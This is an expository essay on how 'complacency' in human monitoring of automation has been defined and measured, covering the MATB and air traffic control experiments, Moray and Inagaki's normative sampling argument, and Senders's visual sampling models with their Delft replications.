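# Normative sampling rates and the diagnosis of complacent monitoring

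## What is complacent monitoring, and how has it been measured?

Supervisory monitoring means watching a machine do a task and stepping in when it makes a mistake. Pilots do it with autopilots, and air traffic controllers do it with software that warns of converging aircraft. The supervisor usually has other work too. Researchers have mostly studied situations in which one person does several tasks by hand while automation runs another, almost always correctly. When the automation does fail, there may be no alarm, and the failure is then caught only if the person happens to be looking.

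One afternoon in May 1976, radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The message that should have warned controllers of a frozen display also failed, and the screens still looked normal. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) listed the incident among the first submitted to a new confidential scheme through which pilots and controllers could report hazards. It also identified growing automation, in the air and on the ground, as a source of human problems that might not be fully understood.

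Supervisors tend to look at an automated task less often than they would if they were doing it themselves, and they miss some failures. People in aviation usually call this complacency. Calling it complacency also criticizes the supervisor for not looking more. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how much looking would have been enough, and the experiments that established the term scientifically did not determine that amount.

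### Definitions

A much-quoted definition of complacency comes from the coding manual that analysts at the NASA reporting scheme used to sort incidents. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the manual's entry, which describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". Later writers often wrongly cite the 1976 quarterly report for this wording. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a MITRE review of complacency research, still starts from this definition. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who asked in 1981 whether the term was any use to air safety, defined it more briefly as a "low index of suspicion".

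Both definitions describe a state of mind, which is hard to identify from an incident report. An analyst who reads that a crew missed a falling airspeed can infer self-satisfaction from the miss and then use it to explain the miss. Critics make roughly this complaint in *Complacency*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. They argue that writers on the subject keep replacing one broad term with another (overconfidence, contentment, loss of situation awareness) without breaking the idea into parts that an observer could look for in what a pilot or controller did. This seems right as a criticism of the early definitions.

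Later definitions lean more on behaviour. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found three features common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard or optimum, and performance visibly suffers, usually because the person misses a failure or responds to it late. The contentious feature is the standard. Without one, an observer can establish only that a person looked less than in manual control, which is better called reduced looking. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires.

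Some researchers have tried to measure attitudes directly. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a questionnaire for "complacency potential", a general readiness to become complacent, and tried it on 139 undergraduates. One item is about whether people save time by using a cash machine instead of a bank teller. Gawron describes a later test by Prinzel and colleagues, who gave the scale to 40 undergraduates and then had them watch an automated system for failures while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. High scorers did worse at the monitoring, but they also did worse at the tracking. If complacent people neglect the automation in favour of their manual work, they should, if anything, track better. Scores on the scale also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The pattern looks more like a general difference in attentiveness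 or effort, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular person looked at a particular gauge too seldom.

### The MATB experiment

Most later work builds on Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which instead counted missed failures. The study tested 40 people in two experiments on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation that runs on a personal computer. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes in detail the procedure of the multi-task experiment, which tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

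Each person did three tasks at once, each in its own window on a single screen. In the tracking window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre. The drift was a sum of sine waves, the fastest at 0.064 cycles per second, or about one cycle every 16 seconds. The fuel window showed an aircraft's tanks and pumps. The person switched pumps on and off to keep the two main tanks at a set level, while flow rates varied and a pump occasionally stopped working for a minute. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wandered around the middle of their scales. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one gauge malfunctioned, and its pointer shifted and began to wander around a point away from the middle.

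Participants did the tracking and fuel tasks manually throughout, while automation handled the gauges. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the red light stayed off and a green "OK" light stayed lit, so the only sign of trouble was the gauge's pointer. The participant then had ten seconds to notice and press the key for that gauge before the fault cleared on its own.

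The researchers varied how many malfunctions the automation detected. In each ten-minute block, it detected 14 of 16 (87.5%) at high reliability, leaving two for the participant, and 9 of 16 (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving seven. For some participants, reliability stayed high or low throughout, while for others it alternated between the two from block to block. This comparison drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that forms when a person first encounters it and strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage such a view and alternating reliability to prevent it.

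Participants first practised all three tasks by hand, with instructions to attend to them equally. They were then told that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel. They were also told that the automation was not completely reliable, so they must supervise it and catch whatever it missed. They completed four 30-minute sessions. The automation was off for the last 20 minutes of the final session, to simulate a total failure.

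People whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. The 1993 paper reports that the gap became substantial at about 20 minutes. When the automation shut down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

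Parasuraman and colleagues considered the obvious alternative explanations in 1992, and most of their answers hold up. The two groups had been about equally good at the gauges under manual control. Response times did not differ, so the better group had not traded speed for accuracy. The better group also did not have more failures to practise on. Over the 100 automated minutes, each participant met 20 failures if the automation's reliability was constantly high, 70 if it was constantly low, and 45 if it alternated, which is the average of the other two.

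One comparison deserves more suspicion than it received, because the fuel management score is an imprecise measure. Tracking and fuel management were no worse in the variable-reliability group, and the study concluded that the group had not caught more failures by taking effort away from these manual tasks. If that is right, catching more failures took almost no additional effort, and the people who missed two failures in three have little excuse. But in a companion experiment on the same simulation, automating the other tasks seemed to improve fuel management, and the improvement was not statistically significant because people's error scores varied so widely. Similar variability could hide a decline in fuel management in the variable-reliability group.

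The authors were also surprised to find that, within the constant-reliability condition, people whose automation failed seven times in ten minutes showed much the same pattern of detection as people whose automation failed twice. People who matched how often they looked to the failure rate should have looked more in the low-reliability condition, and presumably should have caught a larger share of the failures. The study had 24 participants across four arrangements, perhaps six in each, so the lack of a difference is not strong evidence. Still, anyone who argues that these people managed their attention sensibly has to account for this result.

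The second experiment removed the tracking and fuel tasks and left only the gauges. Detection became nearly perfect whether reliability was constant or variable, so the faults were easy to see for someone with nothing else to do. The result also suggests that Langer's idea can't fully explain complacency by itself. If steady automation leads people to form a fixed, trusting view of it, that should happen with or without fuel to manage, yet steady automation did no harm here. Competition for attention also seems to be necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey reached the same view from the wider literature in 2010. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one, in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

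### An earlier study that found little

Four years before the MATB paper, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for the same effect and mostly did not find it, as they reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They worked at the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning aids that would turn the controller from an active participant into a monitor of a largely computer-run system. They expected people with such an aid to rely on it, search less, and do worse than unaided people when it failed, especially late in a long session.

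Forty students each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each with a block of text giving its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. Occasionally three Xs replaced an altitude reading, which was easy to spot. Two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path were harder to spot, because students had to compare the numbers across aircraft. Half the students had an aid that announced these altitude matches. It missed two of the 24, one around the middle of the first half-hour and one near the end. The aided students knew that it would miss a few and that backing it up was an important part of their job.

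The aided students caught 35 of the 40 events that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. Every miss in both groups fell in the last half-hour, which looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Aided students took an average of 28 seconds to find the first event the aid missed, against 14 seconds for the unaided, and a few of them took very long. By the second event the aid missed, the difference had shrunk to about two seconds and was no longer significant. A reasonable guess is that the aid's first miss made the aided students more watchful, though the design cannot separate that from the unaided students getting slower as they tired.

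Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their students took their backup role seriously and kept up their effort. They may be right, but the MATB participants had also been told to back up the automation. A more likely cause is that the radar watchers had no competing task that made them look away. Their other duty was to watch for the Xs, which appeared in the same place as the altitudes, so they could look for both at once.

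Thackray and Touchstone also scored detection far more leniently, because an event stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, while a MATB malfunction lasted ten. If they had allowed only ten seconds, many detections in both groups would have become misses, probably more of them among the aided students at the first event. The two studies' findings about behaviour differ less than their headline percentages suggest.

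### Counting misses and counting looks

Parasuraman and colleagues defined complacency in practice by missed failures, and they did not record where anyone looked. This is a problem for the whole method because a detection score depends on how often a person looks, but also on how long the fault lasts and whether a look is enough to recognise it.

Two people can sample the gauges at rates that differ by a factor of six and still detect the same share of faults. Suppose each fault lasts ten seconds, and one person glances at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognises a fault whenever a glance lands on one. This person catches a third of the faults, about the same share as the constant-reliability group. A second person glances every five seconds, and so gets two looks at each fault, but recognises a shifted pointer on only 18% of looks. The chance of missing a fault both times is 0.82 × 0.82,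 or 0.67, so this person also catches 33%. The second case is plausible because the pointers moved all the time, even when nothing was wrong, and one glance might well not settle whether a pointer had shifted or was only wandering. A later experiment, built around a single failure, examined the possibility that people look at a fault without seeing it.

Researchers in these early studies used indirect measures of looking. Thackray and Touchstone treated the time taken to notice the three Xs as an estimate of general scanning. It stayed steady over the two hours and did not differ between groups, which is fair evidence that the aided students kept scanning the screen, but it cannot show that they were comparing altitudes. In the companion MATB experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small irregularities in the automated task and asked people afterwards what they had noticed. People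 reported 50% of the irregularities when tracking was the automated task, 40% for the gauges and 25% for fuel management. Those figures depend on recognising and remembering the irregularities as well as looking at them, and Parasuraman and colleagues offered them only as a rough estimate. Direct evidence came later, from experiments that recorded eye movements.

Even a complete record of every glance would have shown only how often the MATB participants looked, not whether they looked often enough, because there was no standard to compare it with. Participants were told to focus on tracking and fuel, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. The instructions didn't specify how serious a missed malfunction was, so nobody could work out how much tracking error was worth accepting to avoid one. A person who followed the first instruction closely would rarely look at the gauges and would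 miss many malfunctions. For this reason, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that a missed failure does not show that a person looked too little until someone has calculated how often a good monitor would have looked.

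## Why does a missed failure not prove complacency?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the psychologist Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experimenters had drawn conclusions about attention from counts of missed failures, even though a miss is only loosely related to how often a person looked. They accepted that supervisors can be inattentive. Moray restated the objection in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003).

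Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the MATB experiment with an eye tracker because of this objection. They put its core in a few words: even optimal sampling can miss signals. Sampling here means looking at a display at intervals instead of continuously. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

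1. A person's attention is limited, and can go to only one display at a time.
2. Every look at the automated task therefore costs a look at something else, such as the tracking target.
3. The less often a system fails, the less a look at it is worth, so a good monitor looks at a reliable system only occasionally.
4. A monitor who looks occasionally leaves gaps, and some failures will begin and end inside a gap.
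5. So a monitor who looks exactly as often as is best will still miss some failures, and a miss alone does not show that a person looked too little.

A driver who glances at the engine temperature gauge every few minutes and otherwise watches the road is driving well. If the needle goes into the red for ten seconds and comes back, that driver will almost certainly miss it, and nobody would want them to have stared at the gauge to catch it.

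The claim that reliable systems warrant fewer looks is the easiest to dispute. It holds only if other things are equal, and they often aren't. A failure that happens once in ten years but destroys a reactor may justify more looks than one that happens hourly and spoils a batch of paint. In Bagheri and Jamieson's own later model of the MATB, described in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. But the conclusion requires only that the best strategy leave gaps between looks that are longer than some failures last. Reliability matters mainly because it would explain why sensible people check good automation less often, and so why their misses look like neglect.

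### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitors

Moray sorted monitors by comparing how often they look (their sampling rate) with the normative rate, which is the rate that a stated model calculates to be best for the task. A complacent monitor samples less often than the normative rate, a eutactic monitor samples at that rate, and a sceptical monitor samples more often.

Scepticism in this sense is also a mistake, though it rarely appears in accident reports. A sceptical monitor catches more failures, but the extra monitoring leads to worse tracking, slower fuel management or fatigue. People who measure monitoring only by missed failures will rate the sceptic as the best of the three and may train everyone else to monitor the same way.

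An invented example shows how little we can infer from a single miss. Suppose a fault lasts ten seconds, as in the MATB, and begins at a random moment. Each look takes one second, and a look during the fault always detects it. Suppose also that one look every 20 seconds best balances the burden of looking against the harm of missing a fault. Three people look at regular intervals, one too seldom, one at the best rate and one too often.

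| Monitor | Time between looks | Chance of missing the fault | Time spent looking, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 40 seconds | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| Eutactic | 20 seconds | 50% | 3 minutes |
| Sceptical | 12 seconds | 17% | 5 minutes |

The complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitors can all miss the same fault. If an investigator learns only that one of them missed it, and has no other reason to suspect one more than another, the chance is 53% that it was the complacent monitor, 35% that it was the eutactic one and 12% that it was the sceptic. The miss is evidence of complacency, since it raises the probability from 33% to 53%, but an investigator who treated it as proof would be wrong almost half the time. Catching the fault doesn't rule out complacency either, because the complacent monitor catches one fault in four.

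More failures would help to estimate how often someone looks, but not whether that is often enough. Someone who misses 10 faults out of 20 is probably looking about every 20 seconds, provided that each look reveals any fault present. If missing a fault did more harm than the example assumed, the best interval might be 10 seconds, and the same person with the same record would be complacent; if it did less harm, the best interval might be 40 seconds, and that person would be a sceptic.

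Moray's classification therefore needs two numbers, the observed sampling rate and the normative one. An experimenter can get the observed rate by recording eye movements, or by hiding each display behind a button and counting the presses. Nobody can observe the normative rate, so it has to be calculated from the penalties for looking and missing, among other things.

The original MATB study had neither number. Bagheri and Jamieson mention that Parasuraman's team informally watched people's scanning on video and saw no systematic difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups. Observers can easily miss a difference of a few seconds between looks when they watch informally. But if the team's impression was correct, the wide gap in detection between the groups came largely from something other than how often people looked, and "complacency", in the sense of too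 little monitoring, would not describe it.

### When a miss does count

Moray and Inagaki's argument that a miss does not prove complacency holds only if the fault could begin and end between two looks by a good monitor. If the best interval between looks is shorter than the fault, a monitor who keeps to it will look at least once during every fault. A miss then means that the person waited too long between looks, or looked and did not recognise the fault.

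The ten-second malfunctions in the MATB could easily fit inside a reasonable gap between looks. The radar events in Thackray and Touchstone's study lasted 90 seconds, and the students had little else to do, so it is hard to imagine a sensible sampling model in which they could ignore part of the screen for that long. Their nine misses were probably lapses. But four of the nine came from students with no automated aid, so trust in automation can't explain the lapses. Even when a miss is good evidence of poor monitoring, it can be poor evidence that complacency was the cause.

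It may also be possible to criticise the MATB participants without calculating an optimum. Suppose two groups do the same tasks under the same conditions, and one catches far more failures while tracking and managing fuel just as well. The other group could then have caught more failures without doing its other work any worse, so its performance was not the best available, whatever the optimal sampling rate was. Parasuraman and colleagues reported something close to this for their two groups, and this argument is probably the strongest reply to Moray and Inagaki.

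The evidence falls somewhat short of proving complacency. The fuel scores varied too widely to rule out an undetected drop in performance on that task. The two groups also faced somewhat different conditions. People whose automation stayed highly reliable met two failures in every ten minutes, while people whose automation alternated met an average of four and a half, so each look was worth less to the first group. A low failure rate can't explain the misses of people whose automation stayed unreliable. They met 70 failures and had the most reason to look, yet their pattern of detection was much the same as that of people who met 20. With perhaps six people in each arrangement, this is weak evidence, but it points towards neglect. However, the comparison uses detection scores, and a group can detect fewer failures because its members recognise fewer of the ones they look at.

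Moray and Inagaki were right that the misses did not prove complacency, but that does not show the participants were monitoring well. Anyone who claims they sensibly gave a reliable machine the little attention it needed must also say how much it needed. Without that number, neither complacency nor good monitoring can be established.

### Blaming the operator

Moray and Inagaki argued that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in *Complacency: A Useful Concept in Safety Investigations?*, an article that discusses how investigators use the term and asks whether it is just a label that impatient investigators find convenient.

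The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a widely used scheme for coding the causes of accidents, lists complacency among adverse mental states without defining it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" to be the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Complacency may be a serious problem among track workers, or theLABEL may be so broad that coders can apply it to nearly anything.

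One of those near misses happened close to Bessacarr, in Doncaster, in May 2015. A track team had walked back safely from its work site while trains were running. After lunch they assumed they could do the same, and did not arrange for the line to be blocked. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor, but they also explained that they had taken one safe walk as evidence that the next would be safe. A trainer or manager can address that reasoning, and calling it "complacency" adds little.

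Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance discusses, proposed replacing the label with the questions of whether the person failed to perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. This fits well with Moray's approach, because a model of the best sampling rate must include both an estimate of how often the system fails and a judgement of how much a failure matters. A person who looks too seldom because their estimate is wrong, perhaps because their employer told them that the system never fails, needs better information. A person can also look too seldom because they care less about a failure than their employer does, which may be a disagreement about priorities.

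A 1985 accident shows how hard it can be to separate the operator's responsibility from the designer's. A China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet near San Francisco when its rightmost engine lost power and the aircraft began to swing to the right. The autopilot, which could not use the rudder, compensated by lowering the left wing, but did not show the crew how much it was correcting. The crew were concentrating on their falling airspeed. When the captain finally disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident partly on the captain's failure to monitor the flight instruments properly.

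The Board's finding has some basis, because the instruments did show that something was wrong. But falling airspeed in a large jet also demands attention, and the finding doesn't include an estimate of how a good pilot would have divided a few busy minutes between the airspeed and those instruments. The designer's contribution is easier to see, because how often the crew looked would have mattered much less if the autopilot had warned them as it neared the limit of what it could correct.

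Moray and Inagaki's argument should not reassure designers, because a plant can be unsafe even when its operator is not complacent. A eutactic monitor does as well as the situation allows, but may still miss many faults. Suppose a control room has ten displays, each of which can develop a fault that does damage within five seconds. To catch every fault in time, the operator would have to look at each display every five seconds. If a look takes one second, that would require ten seconds of looking in every five. At best, an operator who does nothing else can look at each display every ten seconds, and will miss half the faults.

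How often an operator should look can differ from how often someone or something must look for the system to be safe. When the system needs more looking than a person can give, the remedy is an alarm, a second operator, a slower process or a machine that fails less often. Telling the operator to be more vigilant won't work, because the operator has no spare attention to use.

*Broken components versus broken systems* makes a related point about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. It replies to a paper by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who objected that investigators and courts now accuse people of "losing situation awareness" as though that explained an accident. The reply agrees that treating the person as a broken component would be wrong, and argues that the whole system of people and equipment, rather than any person in it, has awareness and can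 lose it. Monitoring fits this description quite well, because an alarm also samples a gauge, and a good designer decides how much of the sampling to leave to a person.

### The folk-model dispute

Others doubted that the concept was worth repairing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation of behaviour that researchers have adopted as if it were scientific. They argue that folk models swap one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they can't be falsified, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover.

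The charge that complacency is unfalsifiable applies to the way early experimenters measured it. They treated an operator as complacent if he or she missed a failure and as not complacent on that occasion if he or she caught it, so no result could show a complacent operator catching every failure or an attentive one missing any.

Under Moray's version, a claim of complacency can be tested. If researchers fix the normative rate in advance, an eye tracker can show that a person who missed a failure was sampling at or above that rate, and so was not complacent. His version also breaks complacency into measurable parts, as Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. They proposed that human factors research should put less weight on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, with a model to specify what to measure. Sampling rate is a characteristic of performance, and a model of the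 best rate specifies what an experimenter has to record.

Moray's definition does less to address the overstretching of the word "complacency". Investigators have applied the word to an airline pilot who doubled his rate of climb at the request of the cabin crew, and to an organisation's attitude to parachute training. Neither case is about how often someone looked at a display, so a normative sampling rate would not help to judge either. Anyone who adopts Moray's definition has to accept that it excludes many things people call complacency.

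Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics, and to a 2002 paper by Dekker and David Woods, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three constructs in their title by citing a large body of experiments, and argued that researchers can measure each one separately from performance. This is a good answer to the general charge, because if researchers can measure trust with a rating scale before anything fails, an experiment could disprove the claim that high trust leads to missed failures.

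It is a weaker defence of complacency, which is not one of the three constructs. Evidence that trust is a respectable concept doesn't justify defining complacency by its outcome. A person can also trust a system highly without being complacent, if the system deserves that trust and the person looks at it rarely but as often as they should. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about complacency as the 1993 study measured it, although they overreach if they mean that no version of the idea could be tested.

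Moray's repair may not satisfy Hollnagel and Dekker. Their 2024 paper, *The ironies of human factors*, attributes many of the field's troubles to a habit of viewing people as parts of work systems, a mechanical analogy they trace to Newton and the eighteenth-century physician Julien Offray de la Mettrie. A normative sampling rate seems to be an instance of that habit, since it specifies how many times per minute a person should look, much as an engineer would for a sensor. Moray and Inagaki used the rate to protect operators from unfair blame, but an employer could also use it to discipline them.

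### How far Parasuraman accepted the argument

By 2010 Parasuraman, whose experiment had been the main target of the criticism, had accepted much of it. He and Manzey made a standard or optimum for monitoring part of their account of complacency, so a missed failure alone was no longer enough to show it. They also allowed that shifting attention from very reliable automation to a manual task may be rational. But they kept the term "complacency" and still treated the experiments as evidence of a real effect on attention.

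Moray and Inagaki had looked for a standard in the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering about how often one must measure a changing signal to reconstruct it. Parasuraman and Manzey mainly doubted that the theorem could supply a norm for supervising automation. There is good reason to share this doubt, because the MATB participants only needed to notice when one of four pointers had gone wrong, not reconstruct the pointers' movements.

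## How often must a changing display be looked at?

Moray and Inagaki borrowed a standard that was nearly fifty years old. In the early 1950s the psychologist John Senders proposed that a person watching a panel of instruments works like a single communication channel that serves several signals in turn. Engineers knew how often such a channel must return to each signal to avoid losing information. If people work the same way, anyone who knows how fast each pointer moves can calculate how often a person should look at it.

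### The sampling theorem

Suppose a pointer swings steadily from side to side, completing a cycle every ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds finds it in the same place each time and concludes that it is not moving. Someone who looks every nine seconds catches it slightly earlier in its cycle at each look, so it appears to drift slowly, with a period of 90 seconds. To recover the true motion, a person has to look more than twice per cycle, which here means less than five seconds apart. Exactly twice is not enough, because both looks might catch the pointer as it passes the middle.

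Real pointers move irregularly, but mathematicians can describe an irregular movement as a sum of steady waves. The bandwidth, W, is the frequency of the fastest wave in cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in the 1940s, regular samples 1/(2W) seconds apart are enough to reconstruct the whole movement, including its values between the samples. The lowest sufficient rate is therefore 2W samples per second, known as the Nyquist rate.

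The first benchmark for monitoring is to look at each display at a rate of twice its bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles per second needs a look every ten seconds, and one with a bandwidth of 0.4 cycles per second needs one every 1.25 seconds.

### Adding up the looks

The benchmark also predicts what share of a person's time each display will take. If a look lasts D seconds, a display with bandwidth W takes a share of 2W × D. Suppose a person monitors three displays, each look takes 0.4 seconds, and a designer is considering adding a fourth display.

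| Display | Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Share of the monitor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% |
| D (proposed) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 72% |

Displays A, B and C need 44% of the monitor's time, which leaves plenty for other work. Adding D raises the total to 116%, so the monitor must under-sample at least one display. They could keep up with A, B and C and look at D 1.4 times a second instead of 1.8, or they could look at all four about 14% less often than the benchmark requires. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either option. It also can't be used to tell a monitor who falls short because the panel is too demanding from one who isn't trying.

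The figure of 0.4 seconds per look comes from Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA. It was roughly the average across the studies of instrument reading that Senders knew of, and it includes the time to move the eyes. At that rate a person can look 2.5 times a second, so a panel whose bandwidths add up to 1.25 cycles per second takes up all of their time.

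In the full theory, the length of a look depends on how precisely the person must read the dial. If A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the error that the person can tolerate, each look has to take in log₂(A/E) bits of information, and lasts

D = K log₂(A/E) + C

where K is the time needed per bit and C covers the eye movement. With plausible values of 0.2 seconds for K and 0.1 seconds for C, a reading accurate to half the typical swing takes 0.3 seconds, and one accurate to an eighth takes 0.7. Demanding more precise readings can therefore overload a monitor even if every pointer moves as slowly as before.

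Even when the total is below 100%, the monitor may not keep up, because two displays can need a look at the same moment and one has to wait. Senders and colleagues compared this to a queue. As the total approaches 100%, displays come due together more often and some looks are delayed longer.

### Senders's dial experiments

Senders first tested the idea in the mid-1950s and published the results in 1964. Five undergraduates watched four dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. The number of looks per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that each extra cycle per second of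 bandwidth brought 2.44 extra looks per second, compared with the 2 that the theorem predicts.

The agreement was weaker in the experiments for NASA, which used six dials and five high-school students. The dials' bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second and totaled 1.20, enough to occupy 96% of a monitor's time. Students pressed a silent switch whenever a pointer moved more than 40 units from zero in either direction. After about ten hours of practice, the researchers filmed each student's eyes for around ten minutes. Because of a camera fault and a failed dial, the analysis of the main experiment used only three students' films.

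The films can't be compared directly with the theorem, because when a student looks at a dial and then decides to look at it again, the eyes don't move and the film shows one long look instead of two. Senders assumed that people choose each new dial at random, in proportion to how often it needs a look. On that assumption, someone watching the fastest of the six dials would choose it again 40% of the time, and the film would miss those repeats. The table applies the assumption to the Nyquist rates and compares the result with what the films showed.

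| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Nyquist rate (looks per second) | Predicted visible looks per second | Observed visible looks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The students came fairly close to the prediction on the four faster dials, but looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to. The slope was 1.34 with the correction for hidden repeats and about 0.64 for the observed looks alone.

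The lengths of the looks give some reason to doubt the correction. If as many repeat looks at the fastest dial went unseen as the correction implies, visible looks at it should have lasted about 1.6 times as long as looks at the slowest dial, but they averaged 0.49 seconds, against 0.42 for the slowest. A later run came closer to the prediction. It used filtered random noise instead of the original sums of sine waves, which had a pendulum-like regularity. Looks at the fastest dial averaged 0.68 seconds, against 0.44 for the slowest, and the corrected slope rose to about 1.5. But the researchers had analysed only two students' films from that run.

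Senders and colleagues suggested that students looked at the slow dials so often because they forgot what they had last seen. The Nyquist interval for the slowest dial is almost 17 seconds, during which a student would have read other dials dozens of times. A person becomes uncertain about a reading both because the pointer may have moved and because the memory of it fades, but the theorem accounts only for the pointer's movement. This explanation seems sensible and implies that the benchmark rate is too low for slow displays, at least for people who can't write anything down.

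### Periodic, random and conditional looking

Senders developed three models of how a monitor might choose when to look. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) reviewed them with computer simulations. In the periodic sampling model, the monitor looks at each display at regular intervals, at a rate of twice the display's bandwidth. In the random constrained model, the monitor picks the next display at random, with fixed probabilities that favour faster displays. In the conditional sampling model, as summarised in *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling* (Bakay, 2022), the monitor remembers where each pointer was at the last look and estimates when it will reach its threshold.

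The periodic and random models can give different numbers of missed faults for the same average rate of looking. Suppose a fault lasts ten seconds and the monitor looks at the display every five seconds on average. A monitor who looks at regular intervals will catch every fault, if one look is enough to recognise it. If the looks come at random moments, the chance that none falls within a given ten seconds is e⁻², so the monitor misses about 14% of faults. An experimenter who reported only looks per minute would find no difference between the two monitors.

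The conditional model is the most realistic of the three, because it lets the monitor respond to what a look reveals. A pointer just short of its limit needs another look soon, while one near the middle of its range can wait. In the 1966 report Elkind worked out how long. Suppose the pointer's position averages zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the monitor wants to know if it goes above a limit, L. The last look showed it at Y. The best guess for its position τ seconds later is ρ(τ)Y, where the autocorrelation ρ(τ) starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the reading goes out of date. The standard deviation of the error in that guess is σ√(1 − ρ(τ)²), which starts at zero and grows. The monitor should look again when the chance that the pointer is above the limit reaches the highest level they are willing to tolerate, which happens when

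ρ(τ)Y + nσ√(1 − ρ(τ)²) = L

Here n depends on the tolerated chance, and is 2.33 for a chance of 1%.

In one example, the limit is two standard deviations above the average, the tolerated chance is 1%, and the autocorrelation decays as e^(−τ/10), with τ in seconds. A monitor who has just seen the pointer at its average position can wait 6.7 seconds before looking again. If the pointer was one standard deviation above average, the monitor can wait only 1.3 seconds, and at one and a half, only 0.3. If it was one standard deviation below average, the monitor can wait about 14 seconds. A rule based on bandwidth alone could not distinguish these four cases, because the bandwidth is the same in all of them. It would also give no usable interval here, because a signal with this autocorrelation has no highest frequency, and the theorem would therefore require infinitely many looks.

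The answer also depends heavily on the tolerated chance that the pointer is above the limit. This pointer spends 2.3% of its time there, so a monitor who accepts a 2.3% chance and has just seen the pointer at its average position need never look again. Someone must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable before the model can give a rate.

### The Delft replications

Senders could not test the conditional model properly, because his equipment did not record where the pointers were when people looked at them. Eisma and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran that test in 2018 with a modern eye tracker. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials whose pointers moved with the same bandwidths Senders had used, and asked them to press the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold.

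The average rates of looking were very close to those in Senders's experiments, with a correlation of 0.99 across the six dials. The slope was about 0.6. The Delft team compared this with the theoretical value of 2, but it counted repeated looks at a dial as one. If people do make hidden repeat looks, a fairer comparison is the slope of about 1.2 for the predicted visible looks in the table above. On either comparison, the students looked too seldom at the fastest dials and too often at the slowest, so in Moray's terms the same student was complacent about some dials and sceptical about others within the same minute.

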